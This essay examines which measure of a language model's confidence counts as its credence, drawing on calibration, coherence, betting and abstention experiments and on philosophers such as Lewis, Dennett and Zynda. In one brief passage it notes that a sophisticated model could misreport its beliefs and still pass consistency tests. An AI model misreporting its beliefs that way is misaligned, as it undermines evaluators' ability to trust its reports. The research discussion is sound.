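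A more serious worry is that the model may be imitating how people talk about their confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often those people are right. Suppose people who say they are 90% sure about a kind of question are right 70% of the time. A model that imitates them well will write "90%" where they would, however accurate its own answers are.

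Since good calibration wouldn't rule out imitation, a better test would use questions where the model's abilities differ from people's. Nearly everyone finds it hard to multiply two eight-digit numbers mentally, but a model might do it reliably. If its reports matched its own successes and failures on such problems, imitation would explain them poorly. The results from *ConfidenceBench* don't settle whether the model is imitating people, because a person would also be unsure about the colour of a kiosk she had never seen.

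ConfTuner trains a model to report confidence that matches its own record, using a loss that depends on whether its answers were right. Human raters who prefer confident-sounding answers could push the reports away from that record. Whether a model's reports are more than imitation therefore depends partly on how its developers trained it, and a good result for one model may not hold for others.

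### A credence or a belief about probability?

Even a sincere and accurate report might express something other than a credence. Wagner and Abend want models to report the probabilities of events, but their coin example doesn't distinguish these from credences, because someone who knows that the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads should also be 70% confident of heads. The two can differ, as with the coin that is either double-headed or double-tailed. Its chance of heads is either 0% or 100%, so "50%" would misreport that chance even if it accurately reported someone's confidence.

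If credences were beliefs about how well the evidence supports a proposition, the gap would be narrower, because a report of that support could also be a report of one's credence. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends a version of this view against a proposed counterexample from the philosopher Konek. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the largest known prime number ends in 1 or 3. Her evidence settles whether it has arrived, because she could in principle work out the last digit from what she knows, but she hasn't done the calculation. She is 50% confident that the package has arrived, yet she believes that the probability of its arrival given her evidence is either 0 or 1.

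Lennertz agrees that Amy doesn't believe the probability is 50%. He suggests that she *accepts* it, meaning she takes it for granted for some purpose without being committed to its truth. You might accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land, even if you believe Einstein's theory instead. In the same way, Amy can accept a probability of 50% when she decides whether to ask her neighbour to look for the package.

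Lennertz leaves open whether this acceptance is itself a credence. If it is, Amy has a credence of 0.5 because she accepts that the probability is 50%, even though she doesn't believe that it is. If only beliefs about probability count, she has no credence of 0.5 and merely acts as if she did. But it is hard to deny that she is 50% confident when she would bet at even odds and plan accordingly. However, if an acceptance can be a credence, a person's credence may change with her purposes, which beliefs normally don't do.

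A language model can easily be in Amy's position. Suppose someone asks it whether 17 × 24 is more than 400 and doesn't let it reason first. The arithmetic rules it has learned determine the answer, so "60%" would be wrong as a report of how well its evidence supports the claim, but it could be right as a report of how confident the model is. The questions "How probable is this, given what you know?" and "How confident are you?" may therefore have different correct answers, although testers often treat them as interchangeable.

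The model might also accept 60% only to answer the tester's question, then rely on a different number when deciding whether to use a calculator. Lennertz explains Amy's attitude by looking at the bets she would take and whether she would call her neighbour. We would need similar evidence about a model to know whether it also acts on the number it reports.

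## Which measure best fits the model's accuracy and its choices?

Experiments can test whether a model acts on the probability it reports, and whether its token probabilities predict its actions better. If one measure clearly predicted the model's choices best, an interpretationist would have a good reason to call it the credence. But a good interpretation should also represent the model as mostly accurate and consistent, and the measures differ in that respect too.

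### One answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probabilities in five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, giving 20 settings. Each model wrote its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, changing only the text before the answer. The question, the answer, the stated probability and the mark for correctness stayed fixed. The table gives averages over the 20 settings. AUROC measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

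| Measure | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token score, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the reply | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Token score after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |

The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. It was too low in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt, so the average calibration error hardly changed, although the error changed a lot within individual settings. After the bare question, the calibration errors of stated and token confidence differed by 0.304 on average, and switching to the original prompt changed this difference by 0.287. The switch changed which measure was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 settings. It also clearly changed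 which measure had the better AUROC in 8.

A change of scale can't explain the rise in AUROC. Suppose a right answer scores 0.10 after the bare question and a wrong answer to another question scores 0.20. Any formula that always turns a higher score into a higher result, such as doubling or taking square roots, still gives the wrong answer the higher score, so AUROC stays the same. If the right answer scores higher than the wrong one after the original prompt, then which answer the model is more confident in depends on the context, and no such formula can turn one set of scores into the other.

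Most of the shift came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to raise the token score's AUROC from about 0.15 below that of stated confidence to 0.02 above it. Answers also seem to score higher after the prompt that produced them. After the original prompt, the model's answer to that prompt scored 0.187 higher than the answer it gave to the same question under a different instruction. After the bare question, the two differed by only 0.008. The effect was much smaller when the models chose among lettered options. AUROC shifted by 0.043 on average, and which measure had the higher AUROC never changed.

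Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral. If a model will use the score to decide whether to give its answer, they advise measuring the score under the prompt that produced the answer. This is sensible in practice, but a model's credence about Australia's capital shouldn't depend on whether someone asked for a short guess.

Stated confidence has a similar weakness. When Kim and Kang supplied correct trivia answers for the models to rate, the models gave the standard form of an answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. They gave a right answer only 0.056 more than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs they gave the right answer less.

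Two measures can also be about equally good at detecting errors and still flag errors in different places. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) had two models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, translate from English into five languages, and human annotators marked the errors. They compared five ways of asking the models for their confidence with the models' token probabilities and entropies. Neither kind of measure was clearly better overall at detecting errors, but the two kinds had little or no correlation with each other. Both detected errors poorly, though better than chance, so noise may explain part of the mismatch. A token can also have a low probability because a synonym would do as well, which is no reason to doubt the translation. We can't determine from accuracy alone which of two such measures is the model's confidence.

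### How the measures respond to evidence

Kim and colleagues found that good evidence raised every measure they tried on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, but in other tests stated confidence, token probability and sampling frequency didn't all respond the same way. In one test, the evidence always contained the right answer but varied in quality. For example, it could come from an authoritative source or an anonymous post. Better evidence raised stated confidence and sampling frequency but didn't reliably raise token probability. These results are only moderately strong, with p-values of 0.015 and 0.038 in a study that made many comparisons.

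In another test, the models received evidence that belonged to a different question. Irrelevant evidence should have made no difference, but stated confidence and token probability fell, and only sampling frequency showed no clear drop. The fall in stated confidence was partly reasonable, because the irrelevant text also made the models less accurate. On science questions, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while its accuracy fell from 67% to 53%.

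These results are hard to interpret because the study measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and the evidence could change that answer. When GPT-3.5 received misleading evidence about maths problems, its stated confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. Suppose the evidence leads a model to switch its answer from "408" to "418". Its credence in 408 has fallen, as it should if the model treats the evidence as reliable, but its stated confidence may have risen because it now refers to 418. A better test would measure confidence in the same proposition before and after the evidence.

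### Which measures obey the probability rules?

When Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, its written probabilities were closer to additive than its first-token probabilities. They also tested Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe trained to return probabilities instead of text, and found that it wasn't fully additive either. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about half as much as for Qwen's written probabilities. Random variation between identical calls would produce a difference only about a fifth as large as Jev's. When exactly one of three labels applied, Jev's probabilities for the three summed to 1.14 on average.

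The violations are larger when a model rates possible answers one at a time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) added up the confidence that models gave to the four options of multiple-choice questions. The average total was above 100% with every method tested, ranging from about 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answers and from 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own. Confidence ratings that total more than 100% across incompatible answers are not coherent credences, even if they rank the answers well.

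It also matters whether the model can see its earlier reports. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that beliefs elicited in different conversations often violated rules such as the rule that probabilities must sum to 1, but that stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue. A model that has just given a statement a probability of 70% can subtract from 100 to get the probability that the statement is false. Coherence within a dialogue may therefore show that the model can calculate from its earlier answers, rather than that its separate credences fit together.

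Another rule is that a Bayesian's expected later forecast must equal her present one if the order of the observations carries no information. This is called the martingale property. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.60 on the next toss of a coin of unknown bias. It would raise this to 0.70 for the following toss after heads, and lower it to 0.50 after tails. Its expected later forecast is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. The model violates the property because, before any evidence comes in, its own probabilities imply that its forecast of heads will rise on average. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which language models violated the property in experiments with synthetic data.

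More capable models may be more coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models break some logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones. None of the measures has passed all these tests, but people's credences aren't fully coherent either. Coherence also wouldn't be enough to make a number the model's credence, because a model could report additive numbers unrelated to what it does.

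### Reading credences off bets

Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that we can measure a person's credences through her preferences among bets. His method starts with a proposition she doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin landed heads. Suppose a bet pays one prize if the coin landed heads and a worse one if it landed tails. If she wouldn't mind swapping the prizes, her credence in heads is one half, and she values the bet halfway between the two prizes. By finding more such halfway points, we can build a scale of utility, which measures how much she values each outcome.

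With that scale, we can measure her other credences. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain outcome and a bet that gives her one prize if p is true and a worse one if it is false. Her credence in p is

cr(p) = (u(certain outcome) − u(worse prize)) ÷ (u(better prize) − u(worse prize)).

If the prizes have utilities of 1 and 0 and the certain outcome has a utility of 0.70, her credence is 0.70.

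A bet can decide between two candidate measures. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the normalised bridge principle gave the made-up model a credence of 0.75 that Canberra is the capital, and the additive one gave it 0.60. Suppose someone offers the model a ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 if Canberra is the capital. The expected gain from buying is cr(p) − 0.70, which is 0.05 if the credence is 0.75 and −0.10 if it is 0.60, so the model should buy in the first case and decline in the second. A single purchase shows only that the credence is above 0.70, but we could vary the price to find where the model stops buying.

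The statistician Leonard Savage gave the idea a more general form in 1954. He started from preferences among acts, where an act leads to some outcome in each possible state of the world. His main conditions are roughly these:

- The person can compare any two acts, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Her preference between two acts doesn't depend on states in which they have the same outcome.
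- How she ranks outcomes doesn't depend on the state in which she gets them.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.

Savage added conditions that rule out total indifference and supply enough different events to fix exact probabilities. He proved that anyone who meets all the conditions prefers acts exactly as if she were maximizing expected utility. Assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state, only one probability function fits her preferences. Her utility function is also unique except for its zero and its unit. This result, called a representation theorem, applies even if she never calculates a probability, but it doesn't cover anyone who breaks the conditions.

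Language models can easily make inconsistent choices. A model might accept a bet in one call, then decline it in the next call or when it is reworded. The model also probably doesn't want imaginary points. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that experimenters usually assume human subjects want more money, but have no similarly safe assumption about what a model wants. Experimenters can instead tell the model which outcomes to value, then test whether its choices fit both those instructions and a single credence.

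### Declining to answer

Researchers can also observe when a model chooses not to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. In a separate call, they showed each model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

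GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer them all. When it was allowed to abstain, it skipped 57% of them and was right on 69.1% of the rest. The probability of its original answer predicted abstention much better than the difficulty of the question did. In all four models, token probability and stated confidence both predicted abstention, and each improved a prediction that already used the other. The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

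Stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it contained information about the model's choices that token probability lacked. The measure that best fits a model's accuracy can therefore miss some of what guides its choices. This makes sense for credences, since people act on their confidence even when it is misplaced.

Kumaran and colleagues rescaled the token probabilities with a temperature fitted to accuracy, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o. The rescaled probabilities explained about 15% of the variation in GPT-4o's abstentions, and the raw ones about 6%. This improvement may come from the statistical formula, so it doesn't establish that the model should be read at the fitted temperature. In the formula, a rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.55 changes the log-odds of abstaining as much as a rise from 0.94 to 0.99. Because the fitted temperature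 was as high as 4.1, the raw probabilities were probably bunched near 1, and spreading them out could improve the fit without adding information. If there were only two options and the formula used the log-odds of the answer instead of its probability, every temperature would fit equally well, because changing the temperature only divides the log-odds by a constant.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activity. They calculated the average difference in activity between questions where its best answer was much more probable than abstaining and questions where the margin was small. Adding this difference while Gemma answered new questions reduced abstention to as little as 7%, and subtracting it raised abstention to as much as 66.5%. They regard this as direct causal evidence. But they had used the probability of abstaining to select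 the questions, so the difference may partly represent a tendency to abstain. If so, adding or subtracting it would change abstention whether or not it also represented confidence.

They also found that Gemma's internal activity just before its answer predicted both token probability and stated confidence. When they used this activity to predict one measure, adding the other barely improved the prediction. They suggest that both measures imperfectly reflect an internal state with more than one dimension. This activity is closer to the kind of internal quantity that Herrmann and Levinstein would look for, because it is connected to the model's behaviour, but it separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59. If the model's internal confidence has several dimensions, no single number would capture all of it.

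In another version of the test, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to consult an "oracle" model, which had the correct answers, whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. In all four models, both measures again predicted whether the model consulted the oracle. In GPT-4o, the rescaled token probability had about as much influence on that choice as the threshold did.

### Predicting decisions from one number

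Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether any single number could account for both a model's reports and its decisions in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They described 500 patients to each of nine models and used 16 prompts per patient. Three prompts asked, in different formats, how likely the patient was to have chronic kidney disease, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They did the same for games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who has a secret role, and for predictions of the results of social science experiments.

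Researchers used some of a model's responses to a case to estimate a hidden number z between 0 and 1, then used z to predict the responses they had left out. Without further restrictions, a single number could encode any behaviour, so they required that a higher z always make the positive action more likely. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. One numerical report was nearly as useful for prediction as all the other responses together. For the best models, it gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that those other responses gave.

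Some of the decisions specified payoffs. If a bet gains r points when the event happens and loses 1 point otherwise, its expected value is

z × r − (1 − z),

which is positive when z is greater than 1 ÷ (r + 1). With r = 2, the model should bet when z is above one third. It should make the same decision if missing a case is twice as costly as a false alarm, or if the prompt simply tells it to act above 33.3%. Of three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to switching at the instructed point in all three versions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability when the decision took the form of a bet.

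Switching points depend on the size of the number as well as the order of the cases, so they provide evidence that AUROC can't. Smolin and Wilder tied the scale of z to the models' written probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra started acting at roughly the right value of z, which is therefore evidence that it uses these probabilities at close to face value. For weaker models, Smolin and Wilder suggest that the decisions reflect degrees of belief, but that a model may not hold these directly as probabilities. This could explain why a model would report a 60% probability but refuse a bet at 2 to 1, even though the bet's expected value at that probability would be 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points.

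None of the 16 responses was a token probability or a sampling frequency, so these results don't show that stated confidence predicts decisions better than those measures. A capable model may also handle such prompts by estimating a probability and then applying the rule. In that case that estimate would guide its choice, but perhaps only in tasks that call for a number.

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a model's belief depends on the reasoning it has just written. They sampled several chains of thought for each case from Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, then asked for several probability reports after each chain. Differences between chains accounted for about half the variation in reports on the same case. Reports generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same chain. This favours attributing a new credence to the model after it reasons, rather than one average over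 all the chains it might have written. But reports after one chain still predicted decisions after another to some extent, so the runs also had much in common.

### Testing reports when the utilities are unknown

Yamin and colleagues asked the models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They didn't tell the models what to value, and they tested whether a nearly rational agent with *some* utility function could hold the reported belief and make those decisions.

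Yamin and colleagues prove that a model's reports and decisions fit some agent of this kind if and only if they meet two requirements. The first is that the report contains all the information about the patient's condition that affects the decision. Suppose a model reports 30% for 200 patients but diagnoses only 100 of them. If 45 of those 100 have the condition, compared with 15 of the other 100, the decisions contain information that the reports leave out. The second requirement is that as the reported probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are relatively more valuable if the patient has the condition.

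They tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, but often not by much. Adding the decision to the report reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others. Some of this reduction could be due to random variation, since two noisy signs of one belief are more informative than one. The second condition clearly held in nine combinations and clearly failed in one. The results for the other six were compatible with no change in choices at some levels of probability.

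A model's reported probabilities can be a good guide to its decisions and still break the rules of probability, even in models that did well on these tests. Under those rules, the probability a model reports for a patient should equal the average of the probabilities it would report after learning one more fact, weighted by how likely it thinks each possible value of that fact is. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether models followed this rule, and the mismatches were usually much larger than those of a statistical model trained on the true frequencies.

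Meeting both conditions wouldn't prove that a report is sincere. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still meet them.

### When caution looks like doubt

An error about what a model values can lead to an error about what it believes. Suppose the made-up model has a credence of 0.75 that Canberra is the capital, but counts losses twice as heavily as gains. If it buys the ticket at price x, it gains 1 − x when it is right and loses x when it is wrong. It will stop buying when

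0.75 × (1 − x) = 0.25 × 2x,

which gives x = 0.60. An observer who assumed that gains and losses counted equally would conclude that its credence was 0.60. The bet that was supposed to decide between the two measures would then favour the wrong one.

Offering the same model a ticket that pays 1 if Canberra is *not* the capital provides more evidence. The model would pay at most 0.14 for this ticket, so its two prices sum to 0.74. The prices of a coherent model that treated gains and losses equally would sum to 1. The low total suggests that the model is cautious about losses, but a model with incoherent credences of 0.60 and 0.14 and no such caution would pay the same prices.

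GPT-4o's requests for help are a real example of this problem. The formula fitted by Kumaran and colleagues implies that when GPT-4o's rescaled token probability was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or ask the oracle at a threshold of about 46%. If it followed the instruction exactly, it acted as though its confidence were 46%. Kumaran and colleagues suggest instead that it treats errors as worse than unnecessary requests for help. Its choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

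The choices are also sampled text, so they raise some of the same problems as reading credences from output probabilities. A model might buy the ticket at 0.70 in 60% of runs, and someone has to decide what to infer about its preference from this frequency. Temperature is less of a problem here. Suppose "buy" and "decline" are the only options, each is one token, and the model answers without reasoning. Then the price at which they are equally probable is the same at every temperature, because changing the temperature leaves odds of 1 to 1 unchanged.

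That price can still be misleading if the model has a habit of declining. Yamin and colleagues' framework covers one kind of agent that balances expected utility against a penalty for departing from a default policy, much like a model after reinforcement learning. Suppose the default is to decline four times as often as to buy, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. The agent is then equally likely to buy or decline only when the expected gain from buying is 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14. If its credence is 0.75, this happens at a price of 0.61, so the habit is almost indistinguishable from a credence of 0.60 or a strong dislike of losses.

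Raising the stakes can distinguish the habit from the dislike of losses. If the ticket pays 10 instead of 1, a model with the habit still needs an expected gain of only 0.14, so it is equally likely to choose either option at a price of about 7.36, or 0.736 per unit of prize. A model that counted losses double would still stop buying at 0.60 per unit. The test works only if the model responds to the size of the stakes, which it may not do when the points are imaginary.

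## Is the choice of measure a convention?

Experiments on accuracy, coherence and choice haven't singled out one measure as a language model's credence. An interpretationist might reply that they don't need to, because token probability and stated confidence may be two scales for the same confidence, much as 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius both describe the freezing point of water.

### What an interpreter has to fit

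In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes two 1970s versions of interpretationism. Davidson asked how facts about someone's behaviour determine her beliefs, desires and meanings. David Lewis started instead from all the physical facts about her, including what happens inside her.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing yet about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis isn't asking how we could find this out in practice. He asks how the physical facts make it the case that Karl believes one thing and not another. His answer is that an attribution of beliefs is correct if it fits, more or less, the principles of our common-sense theory of people. He proposes six:

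- **Charity:** Karl believes and wants what he should, allowing for mistakes that we would have made with his evidence and training.
- **Rationalization:** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each act maximizes his expected utility.
- **Truthfulness:** He tries to utter a sentence only if it is true, and expects the people he talks to to do the same.
- **Generativity:** The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
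- **Manifestation:** Unless he has a reason to deceive, the sentences he could be made to utter normally express things he believes to a high degree.
- **Triangle:** His degree of belief in a proposition is the same whether we express it in his language or in ours.

Several of these principles bear on the candidates for a model's credence. Manifestation gives some support to measures based on what a model tends to write. But it connects utterances only with high degrees of belief, and doesn't imply that someone who is 75% confident of a sentence will utter it 75% of the time. Triangle counts against measures that depend on wording. If two of Karl's sentences mean the same as one of ours, his degree of belief must be the same for all three. A measure that gives 0.75 for one wording of the Canberra question and 0.55 for another breaks this rule. Rationalization favours whichever number best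 explains the model's choices.

Lewis assumes that only the physical facts could settle what Karl believes. On this assumption, two physically identical Karls can't differ in their beliefs, and any question about his beliefs that the physical facts leave open has no determinate answer.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compares beliefs to a pattern in a noisy picture. The pattern is real if a description of it and its exceptions is shorter than a list of every dot in the picture. Two people can find different patterns in one picture, each with its own exceptions. Suppose that treating a model's stated confidence as its credence correctly predicts 80 of its 100 choices, and treating its token probability as its credence correctly predicts a different set of 80. Dennett would accept that both interpretations describe a real pattern, and that no deeper fact makes one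 of them the true account of the model's beliefs.

### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson thought that rival interpretations differ less than this. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, quotes his example of someone who values three options at 1, 2 and 3. The numbers −17, −2 and +13 would do as well, because the formula 15x − 32 converts the first set into the second and keeps the gaps in proportion. Davidson makes the same point about weights and temperatures. As Pietroski explains, temperature isn't indeterminate just because two scales measure it correctly.

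Two measures of credence are notational variants only if we can recover each from the other and can adjust the rest of our theory so that it makes the same predictions with either. Someone who switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, must also rewrite every law that mentions temperature.

Davidson's example was about values, whose zero and unit are arbitrary. Lewis assumes the same about degrees of desire. The ends of the credence scale aren't arbitrary, since 0 stands for certainty that a proposition is false and 1 for certainty that it is true. Credences in incompatible propositions are also supposed to add up to the credence that one of them is true. Changing the scale of credences therefore requires more adjustments elsewhere than changing the scale of values does.

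| Change of measure | Can we recover the original number? | Can the favoured answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability to percentage | Yes | No |
| New temperature, two single-token answers | Yes, if we know both temperatures | No |
| New temperature, several single-token answers | Only from the whole distribution | No |
| Excluding unlikely tokens | No, since different probabilities can become 1 | Yes, if answers have several wordings |
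| Product to length-normalized score | Only if we know the number of tokens | Yes |
| Direct to marginal answer probability | No | Yes |
| Token probability to stated confidence | No | Yes |

Suppose a model answering a yes-or-no question gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75 at temperature 1 and 0.90 at temperature 0.5. If its credence is 0.75 and it treats gains and losses equally, it should pay up to 0.75 for a ticket that pays 1 if the answer is yes. Someone who reports its credence as 0.90 and keeps the usual betting rule predicts that it will pay up to 0.90, a different claim about the model. But if she converts 0.90 back to 0.75 before applying the rule, she also predicts that it will pay up to 0.75, and only her notation differs. She would also have to rewrite the rule for adding credences. With both changes, the rescaling passes the test.

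When there are more than two answers, converting one answer's probability depends on the probabilities of the others. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 turned 0.45 into 0.88 when eleven other answers had 0.05 each. If there were instead two other answers, with 0.45 and 0.10, the same temperature would turn 0.45 into 0.49.

Length normalization isn't a change of scale, because it can change which answer scores highest. In the three-city example, the product of the token probabilities was highest for Sydney, but the normalized score was highest for Melbourne. Converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, by contrast, never changes which of two temperatures is higher. If we know that "Melbourne" has four tokens, we can recover its product by raising its normalized score to the fourth power. But that conversion depends on how the tokenizer splits the city's name, so the same normalized score can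 stand for different degrees of confidence.

No formula can convert an answer's direct probability into its marginal probability, which averages over chains of thought, because the same direct probability can go with a marginal probability above or below one half. The direct probability of "Canberra" was 0.55, and seven of ten chains led to it, for a marginal probability of 0.70. If only three had led to it, the marginal probability would have been 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.31, where 0.99 and 0.02 are the probabilities of "Canberra" after chains that did and did not lead to it. The same is true of token probability and stated confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues found to be only weakly correlated.

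### Degrees of belief that aren't probabilities

A similar problem arises for people. The usual way to read someone's credences off her preferences assumes that she maximizes expected utility. In *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000), the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that the same preferences also fit a different account. Replace each credence p with

b = 9p + 1,

so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. If her credence that Canberra is the capital was 0.75, it becomes 7.75, and her credence that it isn't becomes 3.25. These sum to 11, although certainty is only 10, so they aren't probabilities even if we divide them by 10. Now suppose that she maximizes Σ (b − 1) × u, where u is the utility of each outcome. Since b − 1 = 9p, this is just nine times her expected utility, so she ranks every option as before. Her choices therefore can't show that her degrees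 of belief are probabilities.

One reply is that b is only p in another notation. We can recover p as (b − 1) ÷ 9, and the additivity rule becomes b(A or B) = b(A) + b(B) − 1 for exclusive propositions. Someone who thinks that degrees of belief are inner states with definite sizes could answer that there is still a fact about which function the believer's mind contains. Another reply is that the usual account is simpler. This is a good reason to use it, but unless simplicity is evidence of truth, it doesn't show that the account is true. An interpretationist can accept that the choice is a matter of convenience.

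Zynda's b keeps every proposition in the same order and comes with a decision rule that leaves all choices unchanged. Length normalization and averaging over chains can reverse the order of propositions, so his example doesn't show that choosing between measures of a model's credence is also a matter of convenience.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), argue that we shouldn't define credences by bets or preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes but believes the mountain across the valley is Everest. He seems to have credences, though he has no preferences that could reveal them. They conclude that credence is a primitive concept, which we understand through its place in our best theory of rational belief and decision.

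On this view, bets, reports and token probabilities can all be evidence of a credence, but none of them defines it. A language model with no preferences could still have credences, as the monk does. But the view doesn't tell us how to weigh the evidence when the measures disagree. With people, we can draw on our own experience of being more or less sure, and on a long record of how people's reports relate to their choices. We have much less to draw on with a language model.

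### What changes when we can inspect the numbers

Lewis only imagined having complete knowledge of Karl. Chalmers points out that we can get much closer to such knowledge with an AI system, because we can examine the network's parameters and internal activity and test what it would do with a different input. He calls this computational interpretation, which means working out a system's beliefs and goals from facts about its computation and relevant facts about its environment. He imagines a log of the system's thoughts, in which an entry might record a judgement, with credence 0.8, that a certain queen move will win a chess game.

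Someone would still have to decide which quantity in the network supplies the 0.8. Access to the logits gives the exact output probabilities, but a probability of 0.75 for "Yes" could still be only a tendency to say yes. Access helps more by letting researchers change an internal quantity, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the model's answers, reports and choices change together.

Chalmers describes two principles that many theories of mental content rely on. One is that what a state represents depends on the information it carries, and the other is that it depends on how the system uses the state. An output probability can carry information about whether an answer is true, but the network makes little direct use of it. The software samples a token according to the probabilities and passes the network only that token, though later steps can use some of the internal activity that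 produced the probabilities. But a written "75%" becomes part of the text the model processes next, so it can directly affect what the model does.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a representation inside a language model is a belief. A representation can satisfy each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy. On questions where we expect the model to know the answer, its credences should do well by a proper scoring rule, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. This differs slightly from Lewis's charity. If Australia moved its capital after the model's training ended, a confident "Canberra" would be an understandable mistake by Lewis's standard. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer truth to reasonableness because truth is easier to test, so they would leave this question out.

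The second is coherence. Credences should roughly obey the probability axioms and stay the same when we rephrase a sentence. The measure should also work for logical combinations of sentences, such as "Canberra is the capital and Perth is on the coast".

The third requirement, uniformity, is that one way of reading the representation should work across different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it makes the representation useful to us.

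The last is use, which means that the model should rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Suppose the model advises someone to take an umbrella because it is raining. Researchers then alter its internal activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote these criteria for internal representations, but we can also apply them to the candidates. In the table, "token probability" means the normalised probability of "yes", and "sequence probability" means the total probability of all wordings of an answer.

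| Candidate | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability at temperature one | Often good after pretraining, often worse after post-training | Poor in Qwen's answers to separate questions | Same formula everywhere, but it covers fewer of the replies to some questions | Helps predict when models abstain |
| Token probability at a fitted temperature | Good calibration on the questions used for the fit | Can't repair two credences below one half | Poor, since the best temperature varies | Predicts GPT-4o's abstentions better, perhaps because of the formula |
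| Sequence probability | Good calibration in many pretrained models | Additive within one question | Hard to total for long answers | Little evidence |
| Length-normalized score | Mixed | Exclusive answers can total more than 1 | Depends on the tokenizer | Little evidence |
| Sampling frequency | As for sequence probability | As for sequence probability | Depends on settings and grouping | No single run contains it |
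| Marginal answer probability | Good in some tests, poor on hard questions | Additive if every chain finishes | Depends on how long the model reasons | No single run contains it |
| Stated confidence | From very good to very poor | Better than token probability in Qwen, poor when models rate options separately | One scale everywhere, but wording matters | Predicts decisions well in capable models |

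No candidate does well on all four, and improving a candidate on one can make it worse on another. A tester could fit one temperature to trivia questions and another to maths problems, which would improve calibration on both. But the same pair of logits would then mean different confidence in each subject, making the measure less uniform. Accuracy and use can also conflict, as they did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, where stated confidence was worse at detecting errors but still helped to predict abstention. Coherence alone is easy to achieve, since a model that always gives each of four options 25% is coherent regardless of what it has learned.

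Herrmann and Levinstein say that none of these criteria is enough alone, but they don't give weights for combining them. Someone who cares most about error detection could therefore choose a different measure from someone who wants to predict a model's choices, even if they agreed on all the evidence.

### Is one measure privileged?

One could still hold that a single measure is the right one, because few numbers would pass every test. If a number were accurate, roughly coherent, stable across wordings and a good guide to the model's choices, it would be hard to deny that it was the credence. Stated confidence currently has the best evidence of this kind for the most capable models, although Smolin and Wilder did not include token probabilities in their tests of decisions.

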